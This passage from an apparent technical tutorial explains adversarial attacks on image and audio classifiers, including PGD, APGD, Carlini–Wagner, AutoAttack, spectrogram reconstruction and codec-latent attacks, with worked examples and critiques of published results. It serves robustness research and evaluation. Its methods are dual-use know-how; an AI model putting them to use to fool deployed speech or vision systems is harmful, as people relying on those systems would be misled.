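2. Move every value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
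3. Project: clip each value to within ε of the original, and then to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of iterations.

As a formula, with P for the projection,

$$x^{(i+1)} = P\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v^{(i)})\big).$$

Under an L2 budget, the step is the gradient rescaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that. The table shows two L∞ steps on the three-input classifier, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

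| Stage | Input | m |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.30 |
| Random start | (0.66, 0.38, 0.42) | 0.44 |
| Step 1 | (0.56, 0.48, 0.32) | −0.16 |
| Projection | (0.56, 0.48, 0.40) | −0.08 |
| Step 2 | (0.46, 0.58, 0.30) | −0.68 |
| Projection | (0.50, 0.50, 0.40) | −0.30 |

On a linear classifier, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient's signs never change. On a network they do change, so PGD's extra steps can strengthen the attack. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, attacked a network that recognises 27 kinds of event from a raw waveform and a video frame. When they perturbed only the waveform, FGSM lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 33.4%, and PGD to 6.2%. A version with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, lowered it to 3.9%.

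Since the loss surface has many peaks, PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset. The final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, even though the peaks were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative and the attack is well tuned. Later work found many defences on which PGD failed.

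### Automatic step sizes

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. Large steps repeatedly overshoot the maximum loss, while small steps explore too little of the permitted region. The loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

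Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted region, and halves it when progress slows. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, u, and then adds momentum:

$$x^{(i+1)} = P\big(x^{(i)} + 0.75\,(u - x^{(i)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(i)} - x^{(i-1)})\big).$$

At fixed checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-iteration run, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

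- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. It lost mainly on classifiers where PGD with a fixed step size of 2ε worked best, a pattern they attribute to gradient masking.

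### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy can fail when the classifier is very confident. Write f_k for the raw score of class k (the logit), p_k for its probability after the softmax, and y for the true class. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k \nabla_x f_k.$$

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. A small gradient doesn't harm a signed step, but rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. In single-precision arithmetic, p_y − 1 rounds to zero once the true class's score leads by about 17, and the other probabilities also round to zero at a lead of roughly 100. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

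The margin loss avoids the softmax:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k\neq y} f_k - f_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient does not fade with confidence. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} f_k - f_y}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

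where f₍₁₎ is the highest score and f₍₃₎ the third-highest. The loss therefore needs at least three classes, which rules it out for a detector that only decides whether someone has said a wake word. The table shows the three losses for a correctly classified input, before and after multiplying the scores by 100.

| Loss | Scores 10, 8, 4 | Scores 1,000, 800, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.129 | 0 |
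| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.333 |

One of the 43 classifiers had this problem without any artificial rescaling. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 41.2% under APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. When Croce and Hein divided the classifier's scores by a constant, PGD with cross-entropy also became far more effective.

On average across all the classifiers, the choice of loss function affected the attack's strength more than the step-size rule did. The figures below are robust accuracies in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

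| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on individual classifiers the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

A targeted attack can be even stronger, even when any wrong answer counts as a success. The attacker runs it once for each of several wrong classes t and keeps any success. The targeted DLR loss replaces the highest wrong-class score with f_t and uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores in the denominator. Attacking nine targets takes about nine times as much computation as attacking one.

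In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity asked whether a single untargeted attack could match this. Their Variant A computes APGD's first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from DLR, while Variant B reverses the order. The first step has size 2ε, so it moves an L∞ attack to a corner of the permitted region, and the initial loss determines which corner the search starts from.

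Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR phase. In each one, the attack uses the negated targeted DLR loss to push the input away from the class with the tenth-highest score. Once the tenth-ranked classes stabilize between steps, the attack switches to ordinary DLR.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested the variants on 12 robust image networks from four datasets, with 100 gradient steps per run. These are the results for one network with a clean accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an L∞ budget of 8/255.

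| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28 | 272 |
| DLR only | 68.23 | 276 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 275 |
| Variant B | 69.55 | 274 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29 | 1,938 |

Variant A beat plain DLR on all 12 networks, and A+ beat A on every one. The gap between A+ and the targeted attack was at most 0.2 percentage points on 11 networks and 0.7 on the other, a house-number classifier. A+ was five to eight times faster than the targeted attack on the eight networks attacked without extra restarts, but less than twice as fast on the four attacked with five restarts.

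The saving is useful to someone who can do only one run, but it matters less in an ensemble that already contains the targeted attack. On the network in the table, adding any of the five untargeted attacks to the targeted one gave a robust accuracy between 67.25% and 67.31%. All 12 networks are image classifiers trained to be robust, so the study does not show whether the same order of losses helps on audio classifiers or on classifiers with misleading gradients.

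### Looking for the smallest perturbation

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest perturbation has an exact formula. It moves the input straight to the decision boundary, where m = 0:

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,$$

where w is the vector of weights. In the three-input example, w = (3, −2, 1) and δ = (−0.064, 0.043, −0.021), with an L2 norm of 0.080. Under the L∞ norm, the smallest perturbation changes each input by 0.3/6 = 0.05, half of what FGSM used.

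*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an iterative attack on neural networks. At each iteration, the attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the wrong class whose boundary is nearest, and moves the input to that boundary. It stops when the actual network's predicted class changes, and it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

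On GoogLeNet, a 1,000-class image classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap comes from how the methods were compared. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same ε for FGSM on every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image. They also measured both by the L2 norm, although FGSM is designed for L∞.

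Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the size of the perturbation and its effect as two parts of one sum. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\max\Big(\max_{k\neq t} f_k(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The weight λ sets how much the attack's success matters relative to the size of the perturbation, and κ is the margin by which the target class's score should exceed the highest other score. With κ = 0, the second term stops decreasing once the two scores are equal.

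The right λ differs from input to input. In the three-input example, the minimum for small λ is δ = −(λ/2)w, which lowers m by 7λ. With λ = 0.02, the attack stops at m = 0.16 and fails. With λ of 0.043 or more, it reaches the boundary at the point given by the exact formula. On a network, if λ is too large, the first steps move towards the target class regardless of the perturbation's size, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest λ that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of λ per attack, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

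To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each one as (tanh u + 1)/2 and optimise u, which can take any value. This avoids the zero gradients that clipping produces at the ends of the range. They also round the finished image to whole brightness levels and count only attacks that still succeed after rounding. Rounding makes little difference when each pixel can change by up to 8/255, but it matters more for smaller changes, and some of their ImageNet attacks changed only the lowest bit of each pixel.

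Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions on handwritten digits. With a random target class and the tanh method, cross-entropy and the margin between raw scores both always succeeded, with mean L2 perturbations of 4.35 and 3.47 respectively. The same margin between probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Probabilities are nearly flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the decision boundary, so no single λ works throughout the optimization.

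The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), corrects a weakness of DeepFool. DeepFool steps towards the boundary nearest its current point, so it can drift away from the original input. FAB makes the same linear approximation of the boundary, but projects both the current point and the original onto it and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. When the result is misclassified, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, so it follows the boundary inwards. The attack ends with three quick search steps along the line to the original.

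FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the classifier's scores doesn't change its result. It also returns a distance for each input, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε, while PGD needs a new run for each ε.

### AutoAttack

Each algorithm has classifiers on which it fails badly. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

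| Attack | Setting |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The four include a targeted version of FAB because the original needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes.

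*Square Attack* describes an attack that needs no gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each shifted by +ε or −ε per colour channel. At each step, it picks a square at random, sets the perturbation inside it to a new random +ε or −ε for each channel, and queries the classifier for its scores. It keeps the change only if the true class's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do.

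An attack that uses only scores has less information than one that uses gradients, so it should normally do worse. When it does better, the gradients are misleading. One defence that Croce and Hein tested classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. FAB left that figure unchanged, and APGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR. Square Attack, which uses only scores, lowered it to 20.44%, so the defence would have looked considerably more robust without that test. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

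Square Attack also works when a preprocessing operation returns zeros instead of its true gradient. This fault can stop the other three attacks in AutoAttack without making the classifier any less vulnerable. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the leaderboard *RobustBench* (2021) supplements it with adaptive attacks.

### What changes for sound

FGSM, PGD and the minimal-perturbation methods need only a gradient and a norm, so they work on waveforms unchanged. Square Attack is harder to adapt because its squares suit the small two-dimensional filters of image networks. The nearest equivalent in a waveform is a run of neighbouring samples shifted by the same amount. With the log-mel front end from the first section, a constant shift across a whole frame affects only the frequencies 0 and 40 Hz, to which the mel filters give no weight, so only frames containing one end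 of the run would change. A query-only attack on sound needs random changes with energy at audible frequencies.

For speech transcription, attackers use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss from the DeepSpeech attack in the previous section. This loss adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame alignments of the target phrase. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) points out that it is needed because the data does not align the letters with the sound.

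Suppose a recording has two frames and the target is the single letter "a". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.3 in the second, and a blank otherwise, three alignments produce the target:

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.18 |
| a | blank | 0.42 |
| blank | a | 0.12 |

The total is 0.72, so the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33. A targeted attack lowers this loss. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) does so over the whole recording at once, keeping the perturbation within an L2 limit.

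CTC has a drawback similar to that of cross-entropy for images. In their 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner observed that the optimiser keeps making every part of the transcription more like the target, even parts that are already right, which adds unnecessary perturbation. They used CTC to find an initial adversarial example and its alignment, then reduced the distortion by adapting their margin loss to that alignment. The improved attack is reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely character in each frame. With a beam-search decoder, which compares many candidate phrases, the output was often close to the target but not an exact match.

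The length of a recording affects the perturbation budget as well as the loss. At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second command has 16,000 values and a ten-second recording has 160,000, slightly more than a 224 × 224 colour image. If an attack moves every sample by 0.001, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.13 for one second and 0.40 for ten, so a fixed L2 budget allows less change per sample in a longer clip. Under an L∞ budget, a longer clip gives the attacker more samples to use in changing a single label. In transcription, a longer clip also has more letters to change, and each stretch of sound mainly affects the letters transcribed from it.

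Testers usually pad shorter audio clips with silence so that they can attack clips of different lengths together. The attack must set the perturbation to zero in the padding after each step, or it can add sound outside the original recording. It also converges at different rates for different clips. Carlini and Wagner generated their adversarial audio examples in batches but had to fine-tune each one individually afterwards.

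Loudness matters because a perturbation that is faint under loud speech can drown out a whisper. If every sample moves by ε and the recording has a root-mean-square level r, a chosen SNR corresponds to

$$\epsilon = r \cdot 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}.$$

At 40 dB, a recording with r = 0.1 has ε = 0.001, and one with r = 0.01 has ε = 0.0001, or about three quantization steps of a 16-bit file. The step size has to shrink with the budget. A PGD step of 0.0005 is half the budget for the louder recording but five times the budget for the quieter one, where projection would move the attack from one corner of the permitted region to another. APGD adapts automatically because its first step is 2ε, but only if the tester gives it a separate ε for each recording. For very quiet recordings, the tester should also round the result to 16 bits before scoring it, since rounding can shift each sample by up to 15%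 of a budget of 0.0001.

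## Does it matter where in the pipeline the perturbation is added?

The algorithms in the previous section work on the raw input, f(g(x + δ)), and equally well on the features, f(g(x) + η). Recent attacks on speech use a third place, the latent code of a generative model. An encoder E turns the recording into a set of internal numbers, the attacker changes those numbers by ζ, and a decoder V turns the result back into sound:

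$$x' = V(E(x)+\zeta).$$

Perturbing the waveform or the latent representation always produces a playable recording, but perturbing the features may not. With a latent perturbation ζ, the recording can differ from the original x at almost every sample even when ζ = 0.

### Why a perturbed spectrogram may match no recording

Overlapping frames constrain one another because they share samples. For example, a recording of three samples, (1, 1, 1), can be cut into two frames of two samples each, both containing the middle sample. The Fourier transform of a frame (a, b) is (a + b, a − b), so both frames have magnitudes (2, 0). An attack on the spectrogram could leave frame 1 unchanged and set the magnitudes of frame 2 to (0, 0). The middle sample would then have to be 1 or −1 to match frame 1 and 0 to match frame 2, so no recording has this spectrogram.

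*Consistent ICA* (Yatabe, 2020) describes the general case. The framing, window and Fourier steps together make up the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which is linear, so the complex spectrograms of all recordings with L samples form an L-dimensional subspace. Spectrograms in this subspace are called consistent. Any component outside it corresponds to no sound, and the inverse STFT removes it. For the one-second clip in the first section, the 98 frames contain 39,200 independent numbers but cover only 15,920 samples. The best-fitting recording would therefore keep, on average, about 41% of the energy of a perturbation in a random direction.

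An attack's perturbation isn't random, so it can lose more or less than that. Yatabe illustrates the deletion using a speech spectrogram with half its entries missing at random. Converting the spectrogram to sound and back smooths it, filling the gaps from neighbouring entries. A sign-based attack on a spectrogram moves each entry up or down by the full budget, so this smoothing probably cancels part of the perturbation wherever neighbouring entries move in opposite directions.

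Many classifiers keep only the magnitudes, which makes inconsistency harder to diagnose because turning magnitudes into sound requires estimating the phases. If the resulting recording's spectrogram doesn't match the magnitudes, either no recording has those magnitudes or the phase estimate was poor. *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019) points out that the usual error measure doesn't separate these two causes, and proposes a test that uses the log-magnitudes directly.

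Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) faced this problem when they attacked music-genre classifiers in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*. Their networks took frames of 513 magnitudes, with neighbouring frames overlapping by half. After perturbing the magnitudes, they used the Griffin–Lim algorithm to find a nearby spectrogram that a real recording could have.

### What Griffin–Lim does to the perturbation

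Griffin–Lim starts from guessed phases and repeats two steps. It sets every magnitude to its target while keeping the current phase, then converts the result to a waveform and computes that waveform's spectrogram. With A for the target magnitudes, *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (2023) writes the steps as

$$X \leftarrow A\,\frac{X}{|X|}, \qquad X \leftarrow \mathrm{STFT}(\mathrm{iSTFT}(X)),$$

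where the multiplication and division apply entry by entry.

In the three-sample example, the target magnitudes are (2, 0) and (0, 0). With all phases at zero, the inverse transform gives the frames (1, 1) and (0, 0), which have different values for the middle sample, 1 and 0. Griffin–Lim averages the two values and returns the recording (1, 0.5, 0). Repeating the steps gives the same recording.

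| Stage | Frame 1 magnitudes | Frame 2 magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Attacked spectrogram | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Recording from Griffin–Lim | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Frame 2 becomes quieter, as the attack intended, but not silent. Frame 1 changes too, although the attack left it alone.

On real recordings, the outcome also depends on the starting phases because the algorithm converges only to a local minimum, as *GLA-Grad++* (2025) notes. According to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018), some targets, such as artificially created spectrograms, never give high-quality audio however long the algorithm runs.

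Mel spectrograms add a further loss because the reconstruction must first estimate hundreds of frequency values from a few dozen band energies. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this loss as a defence by converting incoming audio to a mel spectrogram and back, which should preserve the speech but may remove the perturbation. An adaptive attacker would need a perturbation that the mel spectrogram retains, which *WaveGuard* argues is harder to keep imperceptible.

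*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) states that rebuilding audio from an adversarial spectrogram poses no technical difficulty, because audio and spectrograms can each be reconstructed from the other. This is true of a consistent complex spectrogram. When the magnitudes have been altered, an algorithm can always produce some recording, but that recording's spectrogram may lack the changes that fooled the classifier. This problem doesn't affect developers who perturb spectrograms only to train a more robust network, as researchers have done with bird sounds, because the training doesn't need a playable recording.

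### An experiment on music

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) tested whether a spectrogram attack still works after conversion to sound. They used GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second music clips in ten genres. One convolutional network classified spectrograms and another classified the waveform directly. They split each clip into 21 overlapping five-second segments and combined the networks' predictions for the segments to decide the genre.

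They attacked the spectrogram network with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. They then rebuilt audio from the perturbed spectrograms and fed it to the waveform network. According to the abstract, accuracy fell from 81.87% to 12.09% for the spectrogram network and from 78.29% to 27.91% for the waveform network.

These two drops come from different attacks on different features. The 12.09% is for BIM on mel spectrograms, and the 27.91% is for FGSM on STFT spectrograms. The 78.29% is the accuracy on clean audio that had gone through the same reconstruction, while accuracy on the original audio was 77.99%. The table compares results that all use STFT spectrograms and the same rule for combining segments.

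| Attack | Spectrogram network (%) | Waveform network, rebuilt audio (%) | SNR of rebuilt audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.64 | 78.29 | over 90 dB |
| FGSM | 16.76 | 27.91 | 14.6 dB |
| BIM | 9.89 | 33.35 | 20.2 dB |

For these results, Koerich and colleagues combined the perturbed magnitudes with the phases of the original recording instead of using Griffin–Lim, so clean audio came back almost unchanged. For mel spectrograms they had to use Griffin–Lim, and even with no attack the rebuilt audio had an SNR of only 8.7 dB. They considered it too noisy to test on the waveform network.

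The experiment shows that a perturbation computed on a spectrogram can survive conversion to audio and seriously reduce the accuracy of a network that wasn't used to compute it. It doesn't show how much the reconstruction weakened the attack, because the classifier also changed. A perturbation computed on one network is usually less effective against another, even without reconstruction. To separate the two effects, Koerich and colleagues could have tested the original network on new spectrograms computed from the reconstructed audio.

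The experiments also didn't include random noise of equal strength. At 14.6 dB, the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude is 19% of the recording's, so ordinary noise might account for some of the drop. This could also explain why BIM was the stronger attack on spectrograms but the weaker one on audio, where its perturbation was almost 6 dB fainter. In a small test, four listeners on average heard a difference in every pair of clips, and most described it as slight background noise.

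### Resizing and rounding images

For images, the nearest equivalent to perturbing a spectrogram is perturbing the picture after resizing. When resizing shrinks a photograph, the output has far fewer values than the input, so some full-size photograph usually shrinks to the perturbed picture. The question is how much the original photograph must change to produce that picture.

In the three-pixel row from the second section, each new pixel is a weighted average of two old ones. Raising both new pixels by 8/255 takes a change of 8/255 to each old pixel. Raising one and lowering the other by 8/255 takes a change of at least 10.7/255 to some old pixel, because changing the middle pixel moves both new pixels in the same direction. In general, a change of at most ε before bilinear resizing is still at most ε afterwards, but producing a change of ε after resizing may take a larger change before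 it. With the same L∞ budget, the best attack after resizing is therefore at least as strong as the best attack before it. It may have no equivalent within the budget on the original photograph.

Enlarging an image creates the same problem as overlapping audio frames. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values and its 224 × 224 enlargement has 150,528, so the possible enlargements occupy about 2% of the available dimensions. If an attack changes each enlarged pixel independently, the result is almost never an enlargement of any 32 × 32 image.

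Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds its pixel values to whole brightness levels. If the original values are whole levels, rounding erases every change smaller than half a level. For example, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about a third of a level, so saving the file removes it completely. An even perturbation needs a norm above 0.76 to survive. Resizing usually produces fractional pixel values, so rounding alters a resized picture even without an attack.

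Rounding matters less for sound, except in very quiet recordings, because 16-bit steps are 256 times finer relative to the full range.

### Measuring the distortion at two stages

A perturbation added at one stage can also be measured at every later stage. Travers and colleagues attacked 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Their main target was VGGVox, a network that uses a spectrogram to identify which of 2,484 speakers is talking. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the waveform, backpropagating through the front end, and measured the largest change in both the waveform and the spectrogram.

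They then changed the objective so that the attack also kept the spectrogram close to the original. With σ(x) for the power spectrogram and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the attack maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),y\big) - \lambda\,\|\sigma(x+\delta)-\sigma(x)\|_2, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

This follows the paper's description of the results, because its printed formula swaps the two weights. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary attack. The best setting was λ = 0.25. Where accuracy had fallen to 40%, this setting produced half the spectrogram distortion of the ordinary attack but 1.25 times the waveform distortion. Above a waveform budget of about 0.001 the advantage disappeared, and the ordinary attack eventually caused less distortion in both the waveform and the spectrogram.

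The size of a perturbation in the waveform doesn't determine its size in the spectrogram, and an attacker can reduce one by letting the other grow. Travers and colleagues also forced an attack on the spectrogram to obey one consistency rule, preserving the mirror symmetry of the Fourier spectrum. The attack still worked, but it required twice the perturbation. They did not impose the further constraints from overlapping frames.

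To find out whether the extra waveform distortion was noticeable, Travers and colleagues paid online workers to rate recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. Each worker first heard six examples with the expected ratings and then judged 30 more. The researchers kept 119 of 150 submissions, rejecting those from workers who rated a pure tone as normal, couldn't hear the samples or admitted answering at random.

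At a budget of 0.001, workers rated recordings altered by the ordinary and two-stage attacks normal almost as often as clean recordings (within 4.75 percentage points). At 0.1, they rated the two-stage attack's recordings abnormal 61.77% of the time, compared with 46.22% for noisy but unaltered recordings. Workers did not compare the recordings with the originals, so their ratings measured whether a recording was plausible rather than whether the perturbation was inaudible. The test included only two clean and two noisy unaltered recordings, and Travers and colleagues deliberately chose recordings that weren't very noisy to attack.

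### Perturbing features and rebuilding speech

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add the perturbation to features from WavLM-Large, a speech network that learned from unlabelled recordings. HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, then turns the features back into a waveform. Both networks stay fixed while the attack adjusts ζ for 50 steps, with the budget

$$\frac{\|\zeta\|_F}{\|E(x)\|_F} \le 0.1,$$

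where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all frames and features. The loss makes the correct transcript less likely and penalises both abrupt changes between frames and energy above 6,000 Hz.

Every attack was computed on Whisper-small, an open speech recogniser, and the same audio was then tested on defended versions of that model. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. VMI-FGSM is an iterative waveform attack designed to transfer between networks.

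| Attack | Undefended | Four adversarially trained versions | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.70–5.86 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.13–9.80 | 15.47 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29–39.14 | 55.36 |
| Feature and vocoder | 75.43 | 67.23–71.26 | 57.03 |

Adversarial training sharply reduced the damage from waveform attacks but barely affected the feature attack. Against WaveGuard, the feature attack outperformed VMI-FGSM by less than two percentage points.

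The vocoder alone does not explain the errors, because speech rebuilt without the attack term in the loss had a word error rate of 6.6%. However, Liao and colleagues report only one figure for this, not one for each defended network. People could still hear the words in the adversarial audio, since ten volunteers transcribed it with a word error rate of 5.47%. The volunteers also found 86% of the pairs indistinguishable.

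The comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage. Liao and colleagues chose each attack's settings by its error rate on Whisper-small, subject to minimum scores from automatic predictors of speech quality. PGD's chosen budget, 0.02 in L∞, was the largest they tried, and its quality scores were still well above the minimum. They also computed PGD without the defended networks' gradients, so its low error rates on those networks show that the perturbations transferred poorly, not that the networks would resist PGD computed on them directly.

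### Perturbing the latent code of an audio codec

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) adds a perturbation ζ to the continuous latent code of the Descript Audio Codec, a neural network for compressing sound. It does this before the codec rounds the code to a limited set of values, so gradients can pass through. A separate generator network learns to produce ζ from the latent code and a target class. During training, the gradient runs from the victim classifier back through a differentiable log-mel front end and the codec's decoder to the generator. Once trained, the generator needs a single pass per recording. Each latent value can shift by at most 2 and must stay between −5 and 5.

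The table compares attack success rates in percent, with untargeted results before the slash and targeted after. C&W is an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's.

| Dataset and task | PGD | C&W | Codec latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, words | 45.65 / 12.63 | 77.60 / 66.22 | 96.58 / 77.65 |
| UrbanSound8K, city sounds | 50.06 / 30.21 | 94.67 / 92.21 | 99.11 / 97.17 |
| TAU Urban 2019, locations | 92.21 / 77.27 | 99.84 / 96.65 | 100 / 94.07 |
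| LibriSpeech, speakers | 99.60 / 12.43 | 99.95 / 82.64 | 100 / 99.80 |

The latent attack took 3.5 to 6.7 milliseconds per recording, compared with seconds for PGD. The latent attack's figure excludes training the generator, a step PGD doesn't require. Generators that produce waveform perturbations directly were also fast, and on Speech Commands one of them reached a targeted success rate of 93.56%, compared with 77.65% for the latent attack. So even when a generator produces the perturbation, the latent code is not always the best place to add it.

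PGD was also a weak baseline. It ran for ten iterations with a budget of 0.01 and a step size equal to the whole budget, so a single step could move a sample from the edge of its permitted range to the middle. More importantly, the latent attack had no waveform budget. Bhattacharya and colleagues report no SNR, no listening test and no classifier accuracy on recordings passed through the codec without a perturbation. The results show that the attack is fast and usually succeeds, but not that it succeeds with a smaller or less audible change than PGD.

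### Whether waveform norms still describe these changes

A waveform norm can be a poor measure of what a decoder does to a recording. Suppose a decoder reproduces a 1,000 Hz tone perfectly except for a delay of four samples, a quarter of a cycle at 16,000 samples per second. The difference between the two waveforms is stronger than the tone, with an SNR of −3 dB, yet a listener would hear the same tone. A norm budget tight enough for ordinary attacks would exclude this harmless change. Liao and colleagues therefore write that "exact norm matching is not meaningful" across their attacks, and compare the attacks at a minimum speech quality instead.

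A latent budget has the opposite weakness, because a limit of 0.1 on relative feature change, or of 2 on each latent value, doesn't correspond to a fixed change in sound. The same limit can allow a faint hiss or a different vowel. If a decoder turns "stop" into something that people hear as "go", a classifier that answers "go" is correct. The human transcripts in Liao and colleagues' study largely rule this out for their attack. Bhattacharya and colleagues' targeted attack on one-word commands has no such check, although a changed word would matter most there.

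These attacks can also succeed without contradicting a robustness result for waveforms. Robust accuracy at a waveform budget ε describes only recordings within ε of the original recording x, and the rebuilt recordings may lie far outside that limit. A tester can check by measuring the distance from x to the adversarial recording V(E(x) + ζ). The distance from x to V(E(x)) shows how much the encoder and decoder change the recording on their own, and classifying V(E(x)) shows how many of the errors occur before the attacker changes anything.

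## What if a preprocessing step has no useful gradient?

Bhattacharya and colleagues added their perturbation before the codec rounded its latent code, so gradients could pass through. An attacker who has to start from the waveform or the pixels can't avoid the rounding in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three reasons why a gradient attack can fail on a system like this:

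- Some steps have a gradient that is zero, missing or wrong. Rounding, quantisation and JPEG compression are examples.
- Some steps are random, so a gradient computed on one run may not fit the next.
- Some steps are long loops, such as a generative model that cleans up an image over many iterations. They have a gradient in principle, but it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way back.

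Any of these can cause gradient masking, in which a classifier looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Adversarial examples still exist, and an adaptive attack designed to handle the problematic step can often find them.

### Rounding

Reducing an image's bit depth rounds each pixel to one of k evenly spaced levels. For pixels between 0 and 1, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* writes this step as

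$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

Three bits give k = 8, so the levels are multiples of 1/7. The graph of T is a staircase whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

Suppose an image has one pixel, x = 0.475, and the classifier is right as long as the rounded value, T(x), is below 0.5. The attacker can use L = T(x) − 0.5 as the loss, with a budget ε of 8/255 (0.031) and steps of 0.01. By the chain rule, the true gradient is 1 × 0 = 0, so PGD never moves the pixel from its starting point. The straight-through estimator replaces the slope of T with 1, as if rounding did nothing. The gradient then becomes 1 × 1 = 1.

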